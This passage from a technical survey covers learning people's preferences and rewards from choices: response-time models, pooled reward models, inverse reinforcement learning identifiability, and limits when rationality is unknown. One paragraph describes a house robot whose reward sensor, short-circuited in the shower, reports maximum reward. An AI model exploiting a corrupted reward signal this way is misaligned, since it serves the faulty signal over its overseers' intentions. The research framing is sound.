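If the analyst does assume symmetry, response times can also rank versions that Ana has never compared. Suppose she chooses Clear over Short 80% of the time. The momentary utility difference is then below zero on 20% of occasions and, by symmetry, above twice its average on another 20%. The latter occasions produce the quickest quarter of her Clear choices, so the slowest time in that quarter corresponds to twice the average difference. If she chooses Clear over Fast 60% of the time, the equivalent cut-off is the slowest time in the quickest two-thirds of her Clear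 choices. The comparison with the longer cut-off time has the smaller average utility difference. If that is Clear against Fast, she prefers Fast to Short. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report remarkable accuracy when they use such tools for prediction.

More specific models can also address the scale problem. In a *drift-diffusion model*, evidence about two options accumulates noisily in a person's mind at an average rate r, equal to the utility difference. She chooses when the total reaches a threshold, +a for one option or −a for the other, so a measures her caution. If response times are ignored, the model reduces to the logit rule with log-odds of 2ar.

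In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) use such a model to train reward models, which are programs that learn to score outputs from people's choices. If a choice of Clear is coded as +1 and a choice of Fast as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is r/a. The choices alone give the product of r and a, which together with this quotient determines both.

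| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of taking Clear over Fast | 80% | 80% |
| Average time | 6 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Log-odds, 2ar | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Average choice ÷ average time, r/a | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Utility difference, r | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Caution, a | 2.6 | 5.3 |

Ben's choices look the same as Ana's, but the times imply that he cares half as much and is twice as cautious. This comparison relies on the model's convention of setting the noise in the accumulating evidence to 1 for everyone. If Ben's noise, caution and utility difference were all twice as large, his choices and times would not change.

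Response times also make learning more efficient. When Ana takes Clear almost every time, further choices hardly show whether the difference is large or very large, but her response times keep getting shorter as the difference grows. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are linear in an output's features, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are included. Using response times also worked better in their experiments on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including preferences between images.

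Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) make a stronger claim in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to infer a new person's reward function from examples of that person's choices. They prove that it can mispredict some people however many examples it is given, and that adding response times fixes this. But their proof is for a simple one-layer transformer, which has to decode everyone's choices with the same linear formula. Under their own assumptions, a standard logit regression on enough of one person's choices would recover that person's rewards, so the failure is due to the network rather than the data.

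The times recorded in adoption logs include reading, which is a practical problem for all these methods. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time people need to take in the options may depend on the text. In Copilot Arena, people took longer to accept the lower completions. Under a drift-diffusion model, this could look like weaker preference, but people who read from top to bottom would also take longer to reach those completions.

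### One wavering person or two groups

Suppose Ana's company removes the names from its log, which now shows that programmers took Clear over Fast 60% of the time. Every programmer might waver and take Clear 60% of the time, or 60% of them might always take Clear while the rest always take Fast. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds the possibility of hidden ties, where people with no preference have to choose and do so at random. The paper proves that anonymous choices between two options cannot distinguish these explanations, but repeated choices by the same person can show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people.

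| Who the programmers are | Two different people disagree | The same person chooses differently the next time |
|---|---|---|
| All take Clear 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% always take Clear, 40% always take Fast | 48% | 0% |
| 20% always take Clear, 80% are indifferent and pick at random | 48% | 40% |

The gap between the two disagreement rates measures lasting differences between people. With choices coded as +1 and −1, it equals half the variance of people's average choices. But repeats can't always reveal ties. If every programmer were indifferent on 80% of occasions and preferred Clear on the rest, both rates would be 48%, as in the first row. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people report that they have no preference identifies the share of ties. Adopting neither version is a less clear sign of a tie, because a programmer may consider the two equally good or consider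 both useless.

Their result for repeats assumes that a person's answers are independent once her tastes are fixed. If Ana repeats her last choice out of habit, her tastes will look steadier than they are. The same pair may also never come up twice in an adoption log. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that most practical learning methods cannot consistently estimate how much people's rewards differ from anonymous data, but they can if the data link pairs of choices by the same person, even choices about different prompts. Including user IDs in the log may therefore help more than adding many anonymous entries.

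### Mixtures that produce the same rates

Larger menus don't remove the need for such links. A 1998 example by Peter Fishburn involves four options, a, b, c and d, and two populations in which everyone is perfectly consistent. Writing abcd for the ranking with a first and d last:

- In one population, half the people rank the options abcd and half rank them badc.
- In the other, half rank them abdc and half rank them bacd.

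Everyone likes a and b better than c and d, so nobody takes c or d when a or b is available. Each population splits evenly between a and b, and evenly between c and d when only those are left. The populations therefore have the same choice rates on every menu.

Populations with the same pooled rates can have different goals. Suppose a and b work correctly, c and d contain a small bug, a and c are readable, and b and d are short. In the first population, half the programmers always favour readable code and the other half always favour short code. In the second, half favour readable code when it works and short code when it doesn't, and the other half do the reverse. Pooled rates therefore can't show whether anyone has a general taste for readability. Asking the same person to choose from {a, b} and then from {c, d} would show whether their preference depends on the code working.

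This problem can't arise with only three options. The share of people who rank Clear first, Fast second and Short third equals the share who choose Fast when offered only Fast and Short, minus the share who choose it when offered all three. The share for every other ranking can be calculated the same way. For larger sets, Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, prove that two mixtures produce the same choice rates if and only if a series of simple swaps turns one into the other. Fishburn's populations differ by a single swap, in which people with different favourites exchange their rankings of c and d.

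Assumptions about preferences can also make the mixture unique. According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Gul and Pesendorfer showed in 2006 that the mixture is unique when the options are gambles and everyone maximises expected utility. But *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that uniqueness fails for several broader classes of preferences over gambles. Identification from linked choices relies less on such assumptions. *Mixture Choice Data Revealing Preferences and Cognition* (2023) shows that suitable data on linked choices can identify both differences in people's preferences and differences in how they think.

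A log may also cover only one menu. In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, a University of Sussex working paper, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) ask when the overall choice shares from a single menu determine what share of people belongs to each type, if the analyst knows only which options each type might choose. The observed choice shares are p = Mπ, where π lists the share of each type and M lists each type's choice probabilities. Kops and colleagues prove that π is identifiable, apart from rare coincidences in the probabilities, exactly when one can assign every type a different option that it might choose. This requires at least as many options as types, so a log that records only whether people accepted or rejected one suggestion can distinguish at most two types.

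"Identifiable" here means only that, if M stays fixed, two different mixtures of types produce different shares. An analyst who doesn't know M may still be unable to calculate the mixture. Suppose some programmers only ever take Clear, others take either Clear or Short, and Short's overall share is 20%. Half the programmers could belong to the second type and take Short 40% of the time, or a quarter could belong to it and take Short 80% of the time.

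Following the same people over three occasions can solve this problem if the types differ enough and each person's choices are independent given her type. Two occasions are not enough, even in the simplest case of two types and two options on each occasion. They give three independent frequencies for five unknowns (one type's share and four choice probabilities), while three occasions give seven frequencies for seven unknowns. The types are still unlabelled, but we can often tell which is which if we know which options each type never chooses.

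### What reward models learn from pooled comparisons

Developers commonly pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward model with the logit rule, as if everyone had the same utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what such a model learns when choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, such as who is choosing or what mood they are in.

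Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, the reward model ranks outputs by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an output is chosen over an alternative. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Suppose 60% of programmers value Clear 1 unit more than Fast, and the other 40% value Fast 3 units more than Clear. These are the same numbers as in the example of Ana's changing moods, but here they describe different people. The reward model scores Clear higher, although Fast has the higher average utility. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The chatbot learns to omit the grants, which helps most users slightly and harms a few greatly.

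The Borda count also depends on which other outputs are in the data. Suppose 60% of programmers rank the versions Clear, Fast, Short, and 40% rank them Fast, Short, Clear. Clear wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Fast wins 40% of its comparisons with Clear and all of its comparisons with Short, an average of 70%. The model therefore scores Fast above Clear, even though most programmers prefer Clear. Removing Short would reverse the order.

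If people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, then under mild conditions the model ranks outputs by average utility. But no method can guarantee this ranking in general, because Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that some populations with different rankings by average utility produce the same comparisons.

One test of the effect of hidden context used a public data set in which some raters chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and others chose the more harmless one. Reward models trained on these choices then scored pairs of answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The model trained only on the harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the model trained only on the helpfulness choices did so for 52.4%, and the model trained on both did so for 25.1%.

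They propose learning a distribution of scores for each output and avoiding outputs with a substantial chance of a very low score. One version reduced the rate of harmful preferences from 25.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. A wide spread of scores can serve as a warning, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues' result implies that anonymous comparisons can't show whether the spread comes from lasting differences between people or from individuals choosing inconsistently.

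Later work proposes collecting richer feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that Chidambaram and colleagues argue for three-way feedback because choices between two options can be insufficient when groups of people differ systematically. Echenique and colleagues instead add response times to anonymous choices. They use a drift-diffusion model to derive a weight for each response time, then make the weight positive if the person chose Clear and negative if she chose Fast. For any one person, these signed weights average to her utility difference, so averaging over everyone gives the population's average utility difference, even if each person appears in the log only once.

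The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preferences estimated separately for each person. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the method scored about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for a logit model that ignored response times. The gain is small, partly because the logit model was already close, and the target itself came from logit estimates.

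The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which lets Echenique and colleagues compare how strongly different people feel. They acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. If Ana decides in two seconds because she reads code quickly, and Ben takes ten because he reads slowly, the method would give her preferences more weight than his even if they care equally.

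## Telling ends from means in sequences of choices

If Ana adopts the Clear version today, her project will be easier to change tomorrow, and if she adopts Fast, it will be harder. She may like readable code for its own sake, or she may find it tedious and adopt it only because it makes later changes easier. A long record of successive choices seems like a good way to find out which, since it also shows what she did once her earlier choices had taken effect.

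Two fields study such records. One is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the inverse problem in 2000. Econometricians were already working on nearly the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. A standard example, from John Rust's work in the 1980s, is deciding when to replace a bus engine. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

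### A model of choices with consequences

Both fields use a *Markov decision process*, which consists of:

- a set of states s, and actions a that the person can take in each state;
- the probability of each next state s′, given the current state and action;
- a reward function f(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one.

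The person cares about the discounted total, f(s₀, a₀) + γ f(s₁, a₁) + γ² f(s₂, a₂) and so on.

Suppose Ana's project is either messy or tidy. Every day she adopts one of two versions, Clear or Fast. Clear makes the project tidy the next day, and Fast makes it messy. γ is 0.5.

The value v(s) of a state is the discounted total she can expect from there on. When she compares actions, she therefore adds the immediate reward f(s, a) to γE[v(s′)], the discounted average value of the state that comes next. Noisy rationality works as before, with this sum in place of utility. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, then

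π(a|s) is proportional to exp{(f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)]) / λ}.

Here λ measures the noise and is the reciprocal of the precision β.

The two fields explain the noise differently. Econometricians assume that Ana always takes the best action but has passing likes and dislikes that the analyst can't see. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that she receives a bonus for varying her choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that both assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities when their scales match. Even with unlimited data, then, the analyst can't tell whether Ana's wishes change from day to day or she just likes variety. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about variety for its own sake.

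If Ana keeps returning to every state, a long enough record shows how often she takes each action in each state and which state follows. The remaining question is whether this information determines her reward function.

### Rewards that produce the same choices

The choices of someone who never errs reveal very little about their goals, since total indifference to outcomes would fit any behaviour. From all the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell selected the one under which the observed behaviour outperforms the alternatives by the largest margin. That rule gives a unique answer, but the data don't support it over another rule.

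Noisy choices reveal more, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the policy π and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

The formula comes from taking logarithms of the choice rule, π(a|s) = exp{(f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] − v(s)) / λ}, and solving for f. Importantly, the theorem holds for any function v, so Ana's choices place no restriction on v.

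Suppose she takes Clear half the time in both states, and λ is 1. The logarithm of one half is −0.69. In the table, a messy project has a value of 0, and a tidy one has one of three values.

| Project today | Version adopted | Indifferent: v(tidy) = 0 | Wants tidiness: v(tidy) = 2 | Enjoys Clear: v(tidy) = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messy | Fast | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Messy | Clear | −0.69 | −1.69 | 0.31 |
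| Tidy | Fast | −0.69 | 1.31 | −2.69 |
| Tidy | Clear | −0.69 | 0.31 | −1.69 |

The three columns give her very different goals, but she behaves identically under all of them, taking each version half the time. In the "Indifferent" column, nothing matters to her. In the "Wants tidiness" column, adopting Clear is always worth 1 less to her than adopting Fast, but every day with a tidy project is worth 2 more than a day with a messy one. Those 2 units arrive a day later and count half, so they exactly offset the loss. In the "Enjoys Clear" column, the signs are reversed, so she likes Clear for its own sake and dislikes the tidy project that results.

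Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they give only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one per state. Ana's project has four rewards and two observed rates, so two numbers remain undetermined. One is a constant added to every reward, which never affects choices, and the other is the number we wanted to find, how much she values a tidy project.

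Reward functions that fit the same choices in this way differ by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and suppose that at every step we pay the person γΦ(s′) for the state she enters and charge her Φ(s) for the one she leaves. Over a sequence of steps, the extra payments add up to

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

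Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where she started, so she has no reason to act differently. In the formula of Cao and colleagues, Φ is −v. According to Kang, the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar essentially proved in 2002 that such shaping is the only ambiguity in their version of the model.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identification results from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous ones. It also proves that, for rewards linear in known features, the squared error of one common method shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded sequences. But the paper weights each error by how strongly it affects the fit to behaviour. An error about whether Ana wants tidiness or enjoys Clear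 doesn't affect the fit, so it can persist while the measured error goes to zero.

### Assuming which things are ends

Assuming that v is the same for every state gives a unique answer. The reward is then λ log π(a|s) plus a constant. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator, because it fits any behaviour perfectly. It treats every choice as an end in itself, and Ana would appear indifferent. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a constant v, by treating the people they observe as if they never looked ahead.

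The opposite assumption is that rewards depend only on the state, so adopting a version matters only through its consequences. If Ana took Clear 60% of the time in both states, the log-odds of 0.41 would have to equal γ times the difference in value between a tidy and a messy project. That difference would be 0.81, and a tidy day would be worth 0.81 more to her than a messy one. Unlike the trivial estimator, this assumption can be contradicted by choice data. If she took Clear 60% of the time when the project was messy and 70% when it was tidy, no reward that depends only on the state would fit, because Clear and Fast have the same consequences in both states.

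Even if rewards depend only on the state, whether we can identify them also depends on how the states are connected. If Ana strictly alternated between writing code and reviewing it, we could add c to the reward for every writing day and subtract c/γ from the reward for every review day without affecting her choices. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition that excludes such cases.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to separate ends from means automatically. It trains one network to tell a person's behaviour from a program's imitation of it, and splits that network's score into a reward and a shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a four-legged artificial ant in which the experimenters disabled two legs after training. A program that had only learned to imitate failed completely, but one that used the separated reward developed a new crawling gait.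 Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only under several conditions, including rewards that depend only on the state, actions whose outcomes are certain, and training that reaches its exact optimum.

Econometricians usually fix the reward of one action in every state instead, an approach that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar. In the bus example this *anchor action* is replacing the engine, whose cost the analyst puts into the model. If the anchor action has reward 0 in every state, the formula of Cao and colleagues reduces for that action to

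v(s) = γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(anchor|s),

where the average is over the states that follow the anchor action. This equation has only one solution for v, and v then determines all the other rewards.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can fit. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions for new circumstances, even when the model fits the original choices perfectly. Both descriptions are accurate, but Rawat and Rust's concern matters more when the aim is to learn someone's goals. If we set the reward of Fast to 0 in both states, Ana comes out as indifferent. But in the "Wants tidiness" column, Fast is worth 2 more in a tidy project than in a messy one, so this anchor excludes that goal without any evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with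 Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also uses a normalisation to single out one reward function, so the same caution applies.

Some anchors are more credible. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on serial fiction, where a reader may pay for a weak episode just to find out how the story ends. Readers can quit at any time, and a story they have quit plausibly gives them nothing further. Setting the reward of quitting to 0 then separates enjoyment of an episode from anticipation of later ones. Ana's equivalent of quitting would be adopting nothing. But she would still have to write the routine herself, which is probably more work in a messy project, so we can't assume this option is worth the same to her in both states.

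### Watching the same person in changed circumstances

A change in circumstances can provide evidence to replace such assumptions. Suppose Ana's company installs a program that tidies the project every night, whichever version she adopted. If she only wanted a tidy project, she no longer has a reason to put up with Clear. Changing how much she cares about the future would also help tell the goals apart.

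| Circumstances | Indifferent | Wants tidiness | Enjoys Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before, γ = 0.5 | 50% Clear | 50% Clear | 50% Clear |
| The project is tidied every night, γ = 0.5 | 50% Clear | 27% Clear | 73% Clear |
| As before, but γ = 0.9 | 50% Clear | 69% Clear | 31% Clear |

Cao and colleagues prove that two sets of circumstances are enough to determine all rewards up to a constant, if the rewards stay the same and the circumstances differ sufficiently. The exact condition concerns shaping functions w and w̃, one for each set of circumstances. The pair is sufficient if the equation

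w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for all s and a

can hold only when w or w̃ is constant, where the tildes mark the second discount factor and the second set of transition probabilities. In other words, no real shaping in one setting may look like real shaping in the other.

Two changes can cancel out, in which case this condition fails. Suppose Ana's discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but Clear now raises the chance of a tidy project by 62.5 percentage points instead of 100. Consequences matter more to her, but her choices influence them less, so under all three goals she would again take Clear half the time. Even when the condition holds, a small change may be too hard to detect to be of much use. If her discount factor rose only from 0.5 to 0.51, an Ana who wanted tidiness would take Clear 50.5% of the time, and it would take tens of thousands of choices to distinguish this from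 50%.

A known end date can also provide the necessary variation. If Ana doesn't care about anything that happens after her last day, she has no reason to consider consequences that day, so her choice shows how she feels about Clear itself. Once we know that, her choices on the previous day show how much she values a tidy project. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which choices made before a known end date identify the rewards up to a constant, but the analyst has to know what the final state is worth to the person. This is a serious problem in Ana's case, because one of her goals might be to leave her colleagues a program they can maintain.

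An analyst can create the variation on purpose. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies players whose full rewards can't be recovered even from infinite data. To find out more, the learner places another player in different environments. A solver's operator could switch the nightly tidying on for some weeks and off for others. Rawat and Rust describe such experiments as a luxury that analysts don't always have.

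These results assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If it can also depend on the next state, some ambiguity remains however the transition probabilities change. Suppose the penalty of 1 in the "Wants tidiness" column is for moving into a tidy project, perhaps because Ana has to relearn where everything is, rather than for choosing Clear. With nightly tidying, she incurs this penalty whichever version she adopts, so she chooses Clear half the time, as she would if she were indifferent. More generally, shaping rewards that depend on the state she actually enters cancel out under all transition probabilities. They no longer cancel if γ changes, so the case of γ = 0.9 would still distinguish this goal from indifference.

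Ordinary adoption logs suit none of these methods well because they seldom record the relevant states. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on routes and daily activities, warns that when a model omits a state, the learned reward may include the effects of the person's beliefs or constraints. If the log doesn't show that Ana's project was messy when she adopted Clear, her response to the mess could look like a liking for Clear.

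### What other kinds of data leave open

An analyst could also ask Ana to compare whole histories, such as two months of work on the project. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward in a single environment, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how people respond. Their analysis allows rewards to depend on the next state.

| What the analyst observes | What remains open |
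|---|---|
| All the best actions of a person who never errs | Any change in the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Choice rates of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and changes that keep each action's average reward the same |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and rewards for steps that can never occur |
| Choices between gambles over complete histories | The same as for noisy comparisons of complete histories, and the unit of reward |
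| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of history | Only rewards for impossible steps |

Comparisons of complete histories can resolve Ana's case if some projects start out tidy and others messy. If Ana wants tidiness, she would rather take over a tidy project. If she enjoys Clear, she would rather take over a messy one, and if she is indifferent, she would have no preference. When every project starts out messy, these comparisons don't help, because shaping changes the total reward of every history by the same amount. An adoption record has a similar gap, since it shows which versions Ana took in each project but not which project she would rather have had.

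An analyst could learn the most about Ana's goals by asking her to compare short stretches, such as a single day on which she adopts Clear and a single day on which she adopts Fast. But the model assumes that she judges each day by itself. If she also considers how each day would leave her project, as most people probably would, her answer again reflects both the version and its consequences.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other does not. But most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities, so they suggest combining data from several environments instead.

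The second row of the table includes a subtle ambiguity. Suppose adopting Clear makes the project tidy only half the time. A reward of 10 when it works and −10 when it fails has the same average as a reward of 0 in both cases, so the two reward functions produce the same choices. If a better version of Clear then works every time, the first reward function predicts a gain of 10 and the second predicts no gain. This ambiguity does not affect predictions in an unchanged environment, but Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data sources, it can leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

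### Impatience that changes over time

So far, Ana has discounted the future at a constant rate. Behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. Under it, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), where k is a constant. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate the difference with a person deciding whether to buy a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits, and 0 for going home. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 before she buys the membership, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

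Skalse and Abate distinguish three responses to this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she won't exercise and never buys it. All three have the same rewards and the same discount function, so an analyst must know a person's type to interpret her choices. The types behave identically if they discount at a constant rate, which is the only kind of discounting that avoids preference reversals in general.

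For noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated types, Skalse and Abate prove that choices determine the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping. They also prove that this ambiguity makes it a problem to separate a person's goals from her impatience. Their result applies to any environment with a fixed maximum number of steps, in which at least one state is more likely after some actions than after others. If two discount functions give the next step different weights relative to the present, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same choices under the first discount function and different choices under the second. This holds for all three types, and also when both discount functions have constant rates. In the earlier table, Ana's three goals lead to the same choices when γ is 0.5 and different ones when it is 0.9, so an analyst who has seen only her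 impatient choices can't work out what she would do if she were more patient.

All these results assume that the analyst knows how the person's rewards produce her choices, including the form of the noise, the discount function and, for hyperbolic discounters, the type. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider this unrealistic, because a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and better models to smaller ones. An analyst who doesn't know the right model may try to infer it from behaviour too, but must then work out both what the person wants and how she errs from the same choices.

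## Why goals cannot be recovered when the chooser's rationality is unknown

Suppose Ana adopts Clear on calm days and Fast on days with a deadline. She may want readable code but choose badly under pressure, or she may sensibly want speed when time is short. An analyst who knew how pressure affects her judgement could tell which explanation is correct. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that even a complete record of her choices isn't enough to tell without further assumptions.

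### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. Her reward function R assigns a score from −1 to 1 to each action in each state. Her planner p turns a reward function into a policy, the full rule of what she does in every situation, and it includes all her errors and biases. If her actual policy is π, a planner and a reward function are *compatible* with it when

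p(R) = π.

One compatible pair for Ana gives Clear a reward of 1 and Fast a reward of 0 on every day. Its planner takes the version with the higher reward on calm days, but on deadline days it takes whichever version is first on the list, which we can suppose is always Fast. We can call this the sensible explanation, since a colleague who knew her might well give it. (To keep the example simple, her choices have no later consequences.)

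A planner also specifies what Ana would choose if she had different rewards. Under the sensible explanation, if she had preferred Fast, she would have taken it on calm days too. We can't confirm this from her record, because it contains only choices she made with her actual preferences.

To make the analyst's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows how the environment works and knows π exactly, including what Ana would do in situations that never arise. The analyst therefore has far more information than a real adoption record contains, and would learn nothing from further observation.

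### Every goal fits every policy

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function, including R.

An analyst can therefore attribute any goal to Ana, such as making her code as slow as possible, and some planner will make it consistent with everything she does, so the identified set contains every reward function. Her policy π hardly restricts the planner either. It rules out only planners that no reward function would lead to π, such as one that always takes the first version on the list, because Ana takes Clear on calm days.

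The same gap appears if the analyst works with probabilities. To update beliefs about Ana's reward function, one needs the probability of her policy given each candidate R:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p.

This requires P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour, which can't be learned from that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

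Goals still cannot be recovered if we exclude planners that ignore rewards, such as the one used in the proof, which arguably should not count as planners. Suppose Ana values Fast 0.5 more than Clear but overrates Clear by 1, and takes whichever version seems better to her. She takes Clear, against her actual preference. Her planner still responds to her wants in the right direction, since she would take Fast if she valued it 1.5 more than Clear. Other misjudgements would fit other choices. To exclude this planner, the analyst would need to know how large her misjudgements can be.

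How much an analyst can infer about a chooser's preferences depends on what the analyst assumes about how she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning which actions are best. If the analyst assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero, the analyst can infer nothing general about her preferences except which action she likes best in each state. If the analyst instead assumes noisy rationality, the paper gives general guarantees on the error in the inferred rewards, which depend on how often she visited each state.

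### How much a wrong guess could cost

Suppose the solver stops offering menus and picks a version for Ana on each of ten days. Clear may be worth 1 to her and Fast 0, or the reverse. If the solver picks Clear on k days, she loses 10 − k in the first case and k in the second, compared with getting the better version every day. The two losses add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. Splitting the days evenly keeps it at 5, the lowest possible.

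The general proof uses the same pairing. The *regret* of a policy is how far its expected total reward falls short of the best achievable total. For a given reward function R, let M be the highest achievable total, m the lowest, and G the total the solver's policy earns. The policy's regret is M − G. If the true reward function is −R instead, the best and worst policies change places, and the regret is G − m. These two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret any policy could have under R, so one of them must be at least half of M − m. If we choose the R for which M − m is largest, every policy risks at least half the greatest possible regret.

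Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proves it for machines whose reward signal may be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Either the shower reading or the reading from baking cakes may be false, and without further information the robot can't determine which activity to choose. A person's behaviour is a similarly unreliable signal of what she wants if her planner could be anything.

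Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has effectively no connection to the true one. They use the result as a reason to state precisely how the two are related. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that published it, likewise thought extending the bound to human preferences had taken little work.

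The bound also describes only the worst case. An analyst who considers R more likely than −R can do better on average, but the reason for thinking so must come from something other than Ana's choices.

### Why changing the circumstances doesn't help

When the analyst knew how Ana's wants produced her choices, a change in circumstances such as the nightly tidying program could help reveal her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2016 analysis by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in which observing optimal behaviour in a rich enough set of environments determines the rewards except for their zero point and unit.

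If the planner is unknown, however, behaviour in more environments is just a longer policy. We can treat the presence of the tidying program as part of the state, so that a single policy covers what Ana does with it and without it. The theorem then applies to that policy. If she takes Clear half the time without the program and 27% of the time with it, one compatible planner produces exactly those rates from any reward function. (The theorem is about policies without randomness, but the same construction works for choice rates.)

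Some ambiguity remains even when we know that someone chooses well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies AI systems assumed to be competent and to choose optimally. It proves that such a system's behaviour in one environment only partly determines what it will do in a new one, because systems with different internal models of the world can behave identically in the first.

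A poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how easily opposite goals can lead to the same action. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that his hand is probably worse. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation. We could watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but to conclude from a deliberate loss that she wanted to lose, we have to assume that she knows how to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of her decision process could distinguish the two cases if we knew what its parts represent.

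### Five explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann call three of the many pairs that fit a given policy *degenerate*. These three pairs are easy to describe, but we learn nothing useful about the person from them.

- The *indifferent* pair has a reward of 0 for everything and a planner that produces π from any reward function.
- The *greedy* pair has a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. Its planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
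- The *anti-greedy* pair has the reward function −R_π and a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

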